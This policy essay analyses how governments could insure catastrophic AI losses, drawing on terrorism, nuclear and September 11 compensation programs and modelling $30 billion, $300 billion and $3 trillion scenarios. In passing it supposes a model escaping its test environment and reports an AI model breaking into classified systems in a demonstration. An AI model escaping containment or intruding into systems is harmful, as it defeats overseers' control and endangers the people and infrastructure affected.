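A free public layer could cancel the incentive in the $100 billion example. If the government covered everything above $20 billion at no charge, the developer would need to insure only the first $20 billion, for a premium of perhaps $20 million plus costs, and would have little reason to buy the $50 million safeguard. If the government instead charged the $80 million that its layer would cost in an average year, the safeguard would be worth buying. The danger therefore depends more on whether the government can price the backstop correctly than on whether the backstop exists.

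The nuclear record is only mildly encouraging. Trout and colleagues report that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest net revenue, whereas they call the terrorism program "a straight subsidy". But a program that hasn't faced a catastrophe would normally show a profit, and fees based on power output are weak evidence that the government can price safety. In return for its backing, a government could also demand security measures, which don't depend on getting the price right. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government share summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which insurers could use to set their own prices.

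The argument that a government would rescue victims and key industries anyway supports charging developers in advance for the public layer, rather than providing it for free.

### Harms that money cannot repair

After a disaster that killed most people, there might be no government left to pay. Trout's 2024 paper acknowledges this but proposes charging developers for the risk anyway, to give them a reason to reduce it. The fee would depend heavily on guesses about the probability of extinction. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US agencies use, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance per training run would mean a fee of $80 billion, and a one-in-a-billion chance a fee of $80 million. Experts have no historical record they could use to judge which probability is closer to correct.

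Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts instead award punitive damages for smaller accidents that show the developer risked an uninsurable one. Trout objects that this might violate constitutional limits on such damages and that juries would have to guess how closely the small accident was related to the large one. Legal uncertainty might also lead companies to spend more on lawyers than on safety.

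Trout and colleagues argue more modestly that insuring accidents with related causes may help control the risk of extinction. An insurer facing a $10 billion claim if a model escaped its test environment would want better containment, which would also make a worse escape less likely. This works only if insurers can price smaller accidents whose causes are related to those of the worst disasters.

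### Bills and official statements up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody in Congress appears to have introduced a bill for an AI backstop, and the bills to renew the terrorism program would not cover AI accidents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* argues that a backstop like the terrorism program would have the most capacity for extreme losses but the weakest political prospects, because no large AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to act.

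The Trump administration has emphasized liability instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department runs the terrorism program, supports holding developers financially responsible and argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). On October 9, a new federal task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". But few precedents settle who must pay when an AI agent causes damage, and a backstop for developers' liability would pay nothing if courts found the developers not liable.

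In October a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Stronger liability could increase demand for a backstop. Electric utilities refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited what an accident could cost them.

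According to CSIS, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June, would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year and have it check them every six months. If the bill became law, an insurer or a future public program could use the audit results.

China has moved faster on insurance. CSIS reports that four ministries are working to expand AI insurance and that the government is building a national risk reserve backed by state-controlled insurers and provincial pilot programs. The aim is to help businesses adopt AI more quickly, so the reserve may not be large enough to cover a catastrophe.

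## Insuring the victims or insuring the developers

Terrorism programs insure the potential victims of an attack. The US program helps insurers pay for damaged buildings, lost income and injured workers. Most of the AI proposals would instead insure the company whose system causes the harm against liability, so victims would have to show that the company is liable before they could be paid.

### What changes with the policyholder

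First-party cover for victims is meant to keep businesses open and credit available after a disaster, whoever caused it. Liability cover for developers is meant to ensure that a company can pay for the harm it does and to give it a reason to prevent that harm.

Insurance for victims and insurance for developers are also priced differently. To insure a factory, an insurer estimates what a month's shutdown would cost that factory, and it can spread the risk over thousands of customers. But it can hardly use the factory's premium to reward a developer for building safer models, since the factory's owner has no say in how they are built. An insurer of frontier developers might have five customers. It would have to estimate the chance that a model causes a disaster and that a court then blames the developer, and one disaster could use up decades of premiums. But it could inspect the system that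 creates the risk.

Insuring only the victims of terrorism doesn't weaken any useful incentive, because no premium would deter a bomber. An AI developer might well respond to a premium, which is why Trout wants the government to charge developers directly. Trout would also make developers strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness, and would make nobody else liable.

Victims can take precautions too. A company can keep another developer's model ready as a backup, or have staff check an AI agent's orders before they go out. Generous first-party cover gives the company less reason to do either.

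### How the United States treated both sides after September 11

Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, President Bush signed the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001). It gave airlines $5 billion in compensation and up to $10 billion in federal credit, and capped what each airline could owe for the attacks at the limits of its liability insurance. Congress later extended the cap to plane makers, airports, security firms and the World Trade Center's owners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001* (2002).

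A FindLaw commentary argued that the cap hurt the families of the people on the planes. The airlines' $1.5 billion of cover would have been ample for those 266 families, but thousands of people on the ground had claims on the same money.

The Act created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which covered people killed on the planes and people killed or physically harmed at the crash sites during the attacks or immediately afterward. Families claimed for the dead. Claimants did not have to prove that an airline was at fault, but they gave up the right to sue anyone except the terrorists and their accomplices. The fund had 120 days to decide each claim and 20 more to authorize payment, and it deducted life insurance and similar benefits from awards.

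*Final Report of the Special Master* (Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, 2004) puts the total at $7.049 billion, paid for 2,880 deaths and 2,680 injuries. Bereaved families received more than $2 million on average, and 97% of them chose the fund over a lawsuit. Administration cost only 1.2% of the awards, partly because Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, and his law firm worked unpaid.

The fund closed to new claims in December 2003, but many rescue workers and residents fell ill later. Congress reopened it in 2011 with a cap of $2.775 billion, raised the cap in 2015 and removed the cap in 2019. By November 2023 the reopened fund had awarded another $12.6 billion to nearly 56,000 people, and it will accept claims until 2090, according to Szymendera's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* (2024). An AI-made pathogen could also cause injuries that appear years later, and the fund's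 history suggests that a legislature would struggle to keep a cap on compensation when people are still falling ill.

The fund did not cover property. Insurers paid their customers and then sued the airlines and security firms to recover the money, a right called subrogation. *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath* (Barry and Kwarta, 2019) describes these lawsuits. Barry and Kwarta were both lawyers for American Airlines, but the sums come from court records. In 2010, insurers and some underinsured businesses settled $4.4 billion of claims for $1.2 billion, or 27 cents on the dollar. The World Trade Center's leaseholder, which had already collected $4.1 billion from its own insurers, sought another $13.7 billion from the aviation companies and settled in December 2017 for about $95 million.

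The 9/11 lawsuits ended without a jury deciding whether the airlines had been negligent. Global Aerospace's *Litigation Arising from the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks Concludes* reports that aviation insurers paid less than $2 billion on more than $30 billion of claims. Taxpayers had paid more than three times the insurers' total through the first victim compensation fund alone.

The leaseholder's own insurance was also slow to pay. Its policies covered up to $3.5 billion "per occurrence", and it fought its insurers for years over whether two planes hitting two towers counted as one occurrence or two. Some insurers had used a form that treated losses from "one series of similar causes" as a single occurrence, and they won. A jury decided against the others. A company whose AI agents made the same mistake at ten plants on ten days could face the same dispute.

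Congress capped liability again in the *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (SAFETY Act) to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism technology. One of the Act's criteria for protecting a product is that the seller faces extraordinarily large or unquantifiable liability, as many AI developers would.

The seller must carry liability insurance, but no more than it can buy on terms that "will not unreasonably distort" the product's price, according to the U.S. Code's *Risk management*. After an attack, it owes at most the required insurance amount. Victims cannot collect punitive damages, and money they receive from other sources reduces their award. For some products, the seller can also use a complete defense against product liability claims, according to Haynes Boone's *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*. Victims cannot sue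 the product's buyers or users, according to the *SAFETY Act for Liability Protection Fact Sheet*.

The SAFETY Act caps a seller's liability at the amount of insurance the seller can afford, even if victims lose more, and provides no public money for the difference. If an AI law capped OpenAI's liability at its reported $300 million of cover, victims of a $60 billion disaster would collect half a cent for each dollar they lost.

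Airlines got a more generous arrangement for later attacks. If the government certified an airline as a victim of terrorism, the airline owed people on the ground at most $100 million in total, and the government was responsible for the rest. Congress repeatedly extended this certification power, which lasted under the U.S. Code until December 2014. Airlines paid nothing for the protection, which came close to a public backstop for a company's liability.

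### One $60 billion AI loss, paid for both ways

Suppose a flaw in one developer's model leads AI agents at thousands of companies to damage machinery and halt production. The companies lose $60 billion, but the developer has $20 billion in assets.

In one version, the government backs the victims' insurance with a program like the US terrorism insurance program, but without a test of motive. Ordinary policies cover $36 billion of the losses. Businesses with no policy or too little cover bear the other $24 billion, as most small British firms would bear their own losses after a terrorist attack. The insurers' deductibles total $16 billion, and the government pays 80% of the remaining $20 billion. Insurers therefore pay $20 billion and the government $16 billion. If claims were paid as quickly as Spain's were after the Valencia floods, insured businesses would have most of their money within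 a year, but the uninsured would get nothing from the program.

Everyone who has lost money, including the insurers and the government, can then sue the developer. If they all settled for 27 cents on the dollar, as the property insurers did with the airlines, the developer would pay $16.4 billion.

In the other version, the government backs the developer's insurance. Ordinary policies exclude losses caused by AI, so every victim depends on a claim against the developer. The law requires the developer to carry $15 billion of liability cover. Private insurers provide the first $5 billion and the government provides the rest. Unless the law imposes strict liability, victims have to prove that the developer was careless. They also have to prove that its model caused their loss, which may be impossible for a factory that used AI agents from three companies.

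Suppose victims with $42 billion of losses win at trial. They would share the developer's assets and insurance, which total $35 billion, and collect 83 cents on the dollar. Victims with the other $18 billion of losses would get nothing, and the developer would be bankrupt. The table shows who finally bears the loss in each case, in billions of dollars.

| | Victims insured, nobody sues | Victims insured, developer settles | Developer insured, developer settles | Developer insured, victims win at trial |
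|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 24 | 17.5 | 43.6 | 25 |
| Private insurers | 20 | 14.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Government | 16 | 11.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Developer | 0 | 16.4 | 1.4 | 20 |

When an insured developer settles, its insurance pays before the developer does. The government would then pay seven times as much as the company that caused the harm, so government liability cover makes sense only if the developer has paid a realistic premium for it. If the developer won in court, neither it nor the government would pay anything, and businesses would bear the whole $60 billion.

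Even successful victims might wait most of a decade, and they might not share the money evenly. The property insurers' settlement with the airlines came more than eight years after the attacks. In 2011 an appeals court ruled that the cap on aviation companies' liability protected the companies and did not create a fund for all victims to share, according to Pepe (2011), in *Second Circuit Affirms $1.2 Billion 9/11 Property Damage Settlement*. The companies could therefore settle with whomever they liked, first come, first served, unless a bankruptcy court or a special law required the money to be divided proportionally.

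### Paying first and suing later

First-party cover pays faster than liability cover, and it pays even if nobody was careless. But it charges businesses for a risk that developers create, and it does nothing for the uninsured. Liability cover puts the cost on the developer and is open to every victim who can prove a claim, including the uninsured, but most businesses can't wait eight years for the money.

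A government can wait for a lawsuit to finish, so it could pay victims quickly, take over their claims up to the amount it has paid, and sue the developer. The 2001 Act gave the United States this right against anyone at fault. Under the fund's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an award does not settle the victim's claim against a third party, so the party at fault cannot argue that the victim has already been paid. But the cap on the aviation companies' liability also applied to the government, which could recover from them only out of the same insurance that other victims were suing for.

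An AI version would therefore need a much higher cap on the developer's liability, or none. The government also couldn't sensibly insure the developer's liability at the same time, because it would be suing to collect partly from itself. In the example, removing the public layer cuts the money available to claimants from $35 billion to $25 billion.

The law would also have to decide who collects first. Suppose each group can prove 70% of its losses. If all claimants shared the $25 billion in proportion to their losses, uninsured businesses would recover $10 billion of the $24 billion they lost. If the law paid them before the insurers and the government, they would recover the full $16.8 billion they could prove. Putting them first seems fairer, since nobody else has paid them anything, although it gives businesses slightly less reason to buy insurance.

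The government might not sue at all. Congress capped the airlines' liability because it feared they would collapse, and a government that relied on a developer's models might do the same. Leaving part of the loss with private insurers would help. They pursued the airlines for years because their own money was at stake.

Feinberg did not think Congress should create another victims' fund in advance. He thought the nation's response to an unprecedented attack justified the 2001 fund, but he could find no other convincing reason to pay the September 11 victims when those of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing got nothing. This is a good argument against promising taxpayers' money to one class of victims, but a weaker one against a program that AI developers pay for, because the risk they create is a reason to charge them before any harm occurs.

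Feinberg also came to favor paying every family the same amount, because individual awards had set the families of firefighters and stockbrokers against each other. He thought victims should keep their right to sue if the flat payment were modest. An AI fund could make a modest flat payment, let victims sue, and deduct the payment from anything a court awarded later.

### An open-weight model and a user nobody can find

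Suing later works only if somebody can trace the harm to a developer that can pay. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's files, so anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Suppose an unknown person uses such a model to sabotage thousands of companies, again causing $60 billion of losses.

Insured businesses would still receive their $36 billion, because the program in the example, unlike the real US one, has no test of motive.

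The right of recovery would be worth far less. A government that takes over victims' claims would have to show, as the victims would, that the saboteur used AI, which model it was, and that publishing the model was careless. Strict liability would remove only the need to prove carelessness. If the developer had run the model on its own computers, its logs might have identified the user, but it has no logs of what people do with an open-weight model on theirs.

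The September 11 cases offer some help. Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled in 2003 that airlines owed a duty of care to people on the ground, even though criminals had crashed the planes. He found it enough that hijackings in general could foreseeably endanger them. But he relied partly on the airlines' control of passenger screening, which put them in the best position to prevent the harm. An open-weight developer has no such control after it publishes the model's weights, so victims would have to challenge the decision to publish, perhaps by showing that the developer's own safety tests had revealed the danger.

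Under Trout's proposed rule that only the developer is liable, a company that stripped out the safeguards and offered the altered model to the public might owe nothing, even though it could have prevented the harm more easily than the original developer.

If the government and the other victims recovered nothing, the loss would stay divided as in the table's first column, with $24 billion on businesses, $20 billion on insurers and $16 billion on the government. Money collected beforehand would be available even if no one found the user. A levy on AI sales would raise nothing from a model that is free to download, but Trout's fee for each training run would also apply to open-weight developers if they trained their models in a country that charged it. Trout proposes spending the fees on research, but the government would have to save them to pay claims.

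## Testing the layers on three AI losses

Whether it insures victims or developers, a government also has to decide what triggers a payment, who pays first and how much it promises to cover. The table compares the main programs and proposals.

| | Trigger | Who pays first | Source of money | Limit of the state's promise | Is cover compulsory? | Claims record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism program | Treasury Secretary certifies an attack meant to coerce | Each insurer: 20% of yearly premiums, then 20% of the rest | Treasury, then surcharges on commercial policies | $100 billion of insured losses a year | Insurers must offer it; customers may refuse | None |
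| UK: Pool Re | Treasury certifies an attack linked to a violent organization | Insurers, Pool Re's fund and reinsurers: £10.7 billion | Premiums | Unlimited loan | No | £634 million for 13 attacks |
| France: GAREAT | Attack meets the criminal code's definition | Insurers and reinsurers: €2.8 billion | Premiums | Unlimited | Yes, in every property policy | €35 million |
| Germany: Extremus | Event fits the policy wording | Extremus and its reinsurers | Premiums | Fixed sum, until the end of 2029 | No | €680,000 and one smaller claim |
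| Spain: Consorcio | Event is on a legal list | The Consorcio | Surcharge on ordinary policies | Unlimited | Yes, for anyone with a policy | €4.58 billion after the Valencia floods |
| Australia: ARPC | Minister declares a terrorist incident | Insurers, ARPC and reinsurers: A$4.2 billion | Premiums | A$10 billion | Yes, in commercial property policies after a declaration | Nothing for terrorism |
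| Caribbean: CCRIF | Modeled loss passes a threshold | Each member, up to its threshold | Members' premiums and donors | No state guarantee | No | $91.9 million to Jamaica in 2025 |
| 2020 US pandemic bill | Pandemic losses pass $250 million | Each insurer: 5% of yearly premiums, then 5% of the rest | Treasury, with no surcharge | $750 billion a year | Only for insurers that join | Never enacted |
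| Trout's AI plan, 2024 | Disaster for which a developer is liable | Nobody before the government | Taxpayers; fees go to research | Not set | Yes, for developers of large models | Proposal |
| AI blueprint, 2026 | Losses too large for private layers | Insurers, a developers' mutual and bond investors | Those layers, then the government | Not set | Not settled | Proposal |
| CSIS plan, 2026 | Model failure, a set total loss and certification | Private insurance, then a developers' pool | Those layers, then the government | Not set | Developers pay into the pool | Proposal |

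Every national program relies on the state to borrow for the largest losses, but no terrorism program has yet needed that borrowing. Only Spain's program has paid out billions, after a flood. There is good evidence that these programs can settle ordinary claims, but almost none about how a treasury would act once the private layers ran out.

The programs differ most in what someone has to establish before a program pays. American officials have to decide why an event happened, while Spanish surveyors mostly have to confirm that it happened. The programs also collect money at different times, with Britain, France and Australia charging in advance and the United States waiting until after an attack.

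### A $30 billion model failure

Suppose a developer updates a model that hundreds of thousands of firms use to process orders, and for three weeks the model makes small errors that nobody notices. The errors are unintentional and cause no physical damage, but they cost the firms $30 billion in lost income and repairs to their records.

The nearest official estimate of such a loss comes from cyber insurance. The Federal Insurance Office modeled an attack on a company that issues digital certificates, which computers use to confirm one another's identity. Revoking the certificates would make logins and websites fail around the world. For 13 insurers with about 60% of US cyber cover, the modeled once-in-50-years loss was $1.6 billion and the once-in-1,000-years loss was $13.9 billion. The larger figure scales up to about $23 billion for the whole market. A $30 billion insured loss would therefore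 be extreme for cyber insurance, though nobody knows whether AI failures will be rarer or more common.

No terrorism program would pay, because there was no attacker. Spain's list does not include software failures. Insurers would owe whatever their policies covered, and the firms would bear the rest.

Dropping the test of motive from the US program might not help much. If the loss fell on all insurers in proportion to their premiums, each would stay within its deductible. The Treasury's 2026 exercise suggests the loss would be spread less evenly, since the government would have paid 34% of the cyber losses. At the same rate it would pay $10.2 billion of this loss. The law would require it to recoup all of that through surcharges, which would have to raise $14.2 billion. This would take about a year and a half at 3% of premium.

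The two 2026 AI plans would cover the event if courts held the developer liable, but neither plan sets the size of its layers. With layers as large as those for US nuclear power, private insurers would pay $0.5 billion, developers together $13 billion and the government $16.5 billion. Private insurers could cover more, since Trout's 2025 study of insurers as regulators puts the upper limit of commercial insurability at about $20 billion. If a developer could buy that much, the developers' pool could cover the other $10 billion and the government would pay nothing. No developer is known to have bought close to $20 billion of coverage.

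### A $300 billion attack on power grids

Suppose attackers use an AI model to find flaws in the control systems of several American power companies, destroy large transformers and leave much of the country without electricity for weeks. According to Trout and colleagues, the head of the National Security Agency told senators that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours in a demonstration.

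This event resembles the attacks Congress had in mind when it created the US program in 2002, so the program might well pay. The Treasury Secretary would have to find that the attackers meant to coerce the government or the public, which would be easy if a group published demands but hard if nobody claimed responsibility.

If the Secretary certified the attack and policies covered the whole $300 billion, the cap would limit total payments to $100 billion. If the loss were spread evenly across insurers, they would pay $65.4 billion in deductibles and $6.9 billion in coinsurance, and the government would pay $27.7 billion. Policyholders would not recover the other $200 billion, so a business with a $30 million claim would receive $10 million. If insurers with only half of all premiums bore the loss, as might happen in a regional blackout, the government would pay $53.8 billion.

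Ordinary policies would probably cover much less than $300 billion, because many businesses would lose power without suffering any damage of their own. If policies covered $100 billion, insurers and the Treasury would pay the same amounts as if policies covered the full $300 billion. Insured businesses would collect in full, and businesses without cover would bear the other $200 billion.

Other countries would treat a similar attack differently. Australia's law excludes computer crime, so its pool might pay nothing. Pool Re would pay for the wrecked transformers unless the attackers were working for a government, but a factory without power could claim only if its own policy covered damage at its supplier. If Pool Re owed the full amount, its £13.1 billion (about $17 billion at $1.30 to the pound) would cover less than 6% of it. The British Treasury would have to lend the rest, and Pool Re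 would need some 800 years to repay the loan even if it used all its premium income.

CSIS's trigger, a model failure, might exclude the attack, since the model did what its user asked. If the law also covered misuse, a tower with layers the size of those in nuclear insurance would leave the government to pay $286.5 billion, or 96% of the loss.

### A $3 trillion engineered pandemic

A pandemic that caused $3 trillion in losses would be fairly small. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in health-related losses in the United States alone.

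The US terrorism program could pay only if someone had released the pathogen as a means of coercion. Even then, the government would mainly share the cost of workers' compensation claims. Its payment would have to be below $80 billion (80% of the program's cap, before any deductible), which is less than 3% of the loss.

The 2020 pandemic bill would have covered much more, and presumably would have paid whether or not somebody had made the virus. But its $750 billion cap would still have left three-quarters of the $3 trillion outside the program.

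The AI tower would hardly reduce the government's bill, because insurers and developers would contribute only $13.5 billion, less than half of 1% of the loss, and the developers might be insolvent by then. For a loss this large, the choice of layers makes almost no difference to who pays. The state would borrow the money, ration its help, or leave people to bear their own losses.

### How long repayment would take

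The US program recovers its money through a surcharge on commercial policyholders. The discretionary part of the surcharge is limited to 3% of premiums a year, which would raise $9.8 billion from the $327.0 billion of eligible premiums that the Federal Insurance Office reports for 2025.

There is no comparable official total for AI developers' revenue, partly because Google and Meta sell AI inside much larger businesses, so the table assumes $100 billion a year. It also includes a levy on the construction of AI data centers and other infrastructure. Trout and colleagues cite projected spending of about $400 billion a year on this construction.

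| Base of a 3% charge | Raised each year | Years to recover $30 billion | $300 billion | $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial premiums, $327 billion | $9.8 billion | 3.1 | 31 | 306 |
| AI developers' revenue, assumed $100 billion | $3 billion | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI infrastructure spending, $400 billion | $12 billion | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |

These figures ignore interest, which changes the answer for the larger sums. If the government borrowed $300 billion at 4%, interest alone would cost $12 billion a year. The premium surcharge would not cover that, and the infrastructure levy would only just cover it, so the debt would not shrink unless the base grew. Even without interest, repaying $300 billion in ten years would take a premium surcharge of about 9%, and repaying $3 trillion in 30 years would take 31%. A surcharge of 31% would drive many businesses to drop their cover.

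A disaster could also shrink the premium base. Commercial premiums are fairly stable because insurers raise prices after a large loss. Property premiums rose 5% after September 11, according to Trout and colleagues. A pandemic that closed businesses would shrink the base more, but even if premiums fell by a tenth, recovering $30 billion would take 3.4 years instead of 3.1.

Developers' revenue is much more fragile. If customers or regulators cut AI use in half after a catastrophe, recovering the $30 billion would take 20 years, and the developer that caused the catastrophe might no longer exist. Infrastructure spending could fall even faster, since companies can cancel a data center more easily than customers can replace software they depend on. General tax revenue might fall too, because the top AI companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared.

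Before a disaster, the AI industry is an unusually good base for a levy. Business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If developers' revenue started at $100 billion and only doubled each year, a 3% levy would collect $45 billion in four years. An AI pool has a stronger reason to charge in advance than any terrorism pool, because an AI disaster could destroy the income of the companies paying the levy, while a bomb in London doesn't destroy the income of the people who pay Pool Re's premiums.

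### Which features would still work

Of the programs' main features, yearly loss scenarios would carry over almost unchanged and certification by intent would fail. The others would need altering.

A government could start a yearly scenario exercise for AI at once, because the Treasury's version requires neither a past disaster nor a government guarantee. The AI exercise would have to include liability policies. The Treasury has included them only once, in 2020, because it is hard to predict whom victims would sue. Liability made up 12% of insured losses from September 11 by an estimate the Federal Insurance Office cites, and 23% by one Webel cites. After an AI failure, it could be most of the loss. The Treasury also exempts small insurers, which would be a mistake for AI if they write many of the specialist policies.

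Certifying events by intent would exclude the $30 billion failure and could delay help after the other two events until investigators found the attacker. Terrorism pools already struggle with this. At their international conference in March 2026, they discussed how hard it is to attribute attacks and how terrorism increasingly overlaps with cyber risk. An AI program could instead have officials certify whether a listed event had occurred and whether losses had passed a set amount. The list would need to include misuse as well as malfunction.

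**Retentions scaled to premiums.** Because the US deductible scales with premiums, it works well for a large insurer with many kinds of customer but badly for a company that writes little premium against very large limits, as captives often do. In the Treasury's 2025 exercise, which imagined an attack in Newark, federal payments came to $281 million. Captives would have received 98% of that, and the large domestic insurers nothing.

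AI developers could exploit the same weakness. Suppose a developer set up a captive that collected $50 million in premiums and then owed $5 billion in claims. Under the US formula, the captive's deductible would be $10 million, and the government would pay almost $4 billion. Premiums can be a poor measure of exposure. Cyber insurers that reported to the Treasury had $1.94 trillion of cover outstanding on $4.79 billion of premiums, about $405 of cover for each dollar of premium. A developer's retention should instead depend on its revenue or assets, and an insurer's retention should depend on the limits it has exposed to AI. If the retention were 5% of revenue, a developer with $40 billion in sales would bear the first $2 billion of losses.

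An AI reserve funded by a 3% levy on $100 billion of annual revenue would take ten years to reach $30 billion, and a failure could easily come sooner. The reserve would therefore need a government loan behind it from the first day, and safer assets than Pool Re's. It could eventually pay for a failure like the first example. It would cover only a small part of the other two losses, where its main value would be in making developers pay for risk before they caused harm.

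Surcharges imposed after a loss work for losses in the tens of billions of dollars and need no fund. But a surcharge on commercial policies would make a bakery pay for a developer's mistake, which is harder to defend than sharing the cost of a terrorist attack. A law could require developers to pay first and charge policyholders only for what developers could not pay within, say, five years. Once the debt passed about $245 billion, a 3% surcharge would no longer cover interest at 4%, and it would be more honest to use ordinary taxes.

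An AI program should cap the government's payments, because no government can price an unlimited promise for AI. The flaw in the American cap is that it has stayed at $100 billion since 2002 while insurers' deductibles have risen with premiums. Eligible premiums grew by an average of 5.9% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, total deductibles would reach $100 billion around 2033, and a loss spread evenly across all insurers would then bring no federal money, however large it was. At the latest year's growth of 2.4%, this would not happen until the 2040s. Losses from an AI failure would spread widely, so an AI program should raise its cap along with its retentions.

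After the grid attack, Congress would probably pay some of the $200 billion above the cap, even if the law did not require it. The fee for the public layer should reflect that likely help.

**Compulsory purchase** is more useful for AI than for terrorism, as long as the public layer exists first. Without that layer, a duty to cover AI losses could push insurers out of the market. The broker Aon told the Treasury that a property insurer can avoid selling terrorism cover by pricing it too high, whereas a workers' compensation insurer without the federal program could only leave the business. The easiest version for victims would include AI cover in ordinary property policies, as France does for terrorism. The law would have to set how much cover developers buy, because a company that expects a rescue will buy too little.

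### A risk that the developer can reduce

Unlike a terrorism program, an AI program can charge the people who create the danger, and the sums would be large enough to change what companies do. A developer with $40 billion of revenue would pay $1.2 billion a year under a 3% levy, and halving the rate for good safety results would save it $600 million a year. In the terrorism example, a similar reward for a building owner came to about $5,000.

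Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce the risk to others. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave operators of critical infrastructure early access, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws that month with the model's help, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Unlike a flat levy on revenue, a fee based on risk could directly reward such a decision.

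Developers might not respond if they expect the state to rescue them. Trout calls this charity hazard and says it requires a disaster large enough to force an emergency response and an industry that seems too important to fail. Frontier AI could meet both conditions. Nuclear operators had much to lose from one another's accidents, yet by Trout's account they formed neither a mutual insurer nor an effective self-regulatory body until after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, when they also began to pay premiums upfront. This is only one industry, but its history suggests that a government should not wait for AI developers to form a mutual voluntarily.

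### A hazard that grows between renewals

The 2026 bills would extend the terrorism program for seven years on nearly the same terms. This is reasonable for bombs, whose destructive power changes slowly. But if the length of task an AI agent can complete alone keeps doubling every four months, an agent that could work for an hour when a 12-month policy began could work for eight hours when it ended. Over seven years, the same trend would multiply that hour by about two million. Nobody should take that projection literally, but it makes fixing any number for that long hard to defend.

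Insurers would be slow to notice the change from their own records. Trout and colleagues warn that claims data can take a year or more to influence underwriting, by which time many of its lessons will be out of date.

An expiry date every year or two would force Congress to review the program regularly, but it would also bring back the clauses that cancel cover when the program lapses. It would be better to guarantee the public layer for a long period, such as ten years, and let an agency adjust the fee, the retention and the list of covered events each year within limits set by Congress. Britain already lets its Treasury renegotiate Pool Re's terms without a vote in Parliament, though only every five years. Developers might lobby the agency for low fees, which is one reason to publish the evidence behind each change.

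Charging insurers for a government backstop may also do more than a deadline to make it temporary. After the riots of the late 1960s, insurers withdrew from many American cities, and in 1968 Congress created a federal riot reinsurance program that charged insurers a premium. Private reinsurers eventually came back, and the program ended in 1985, as Webel recounts.
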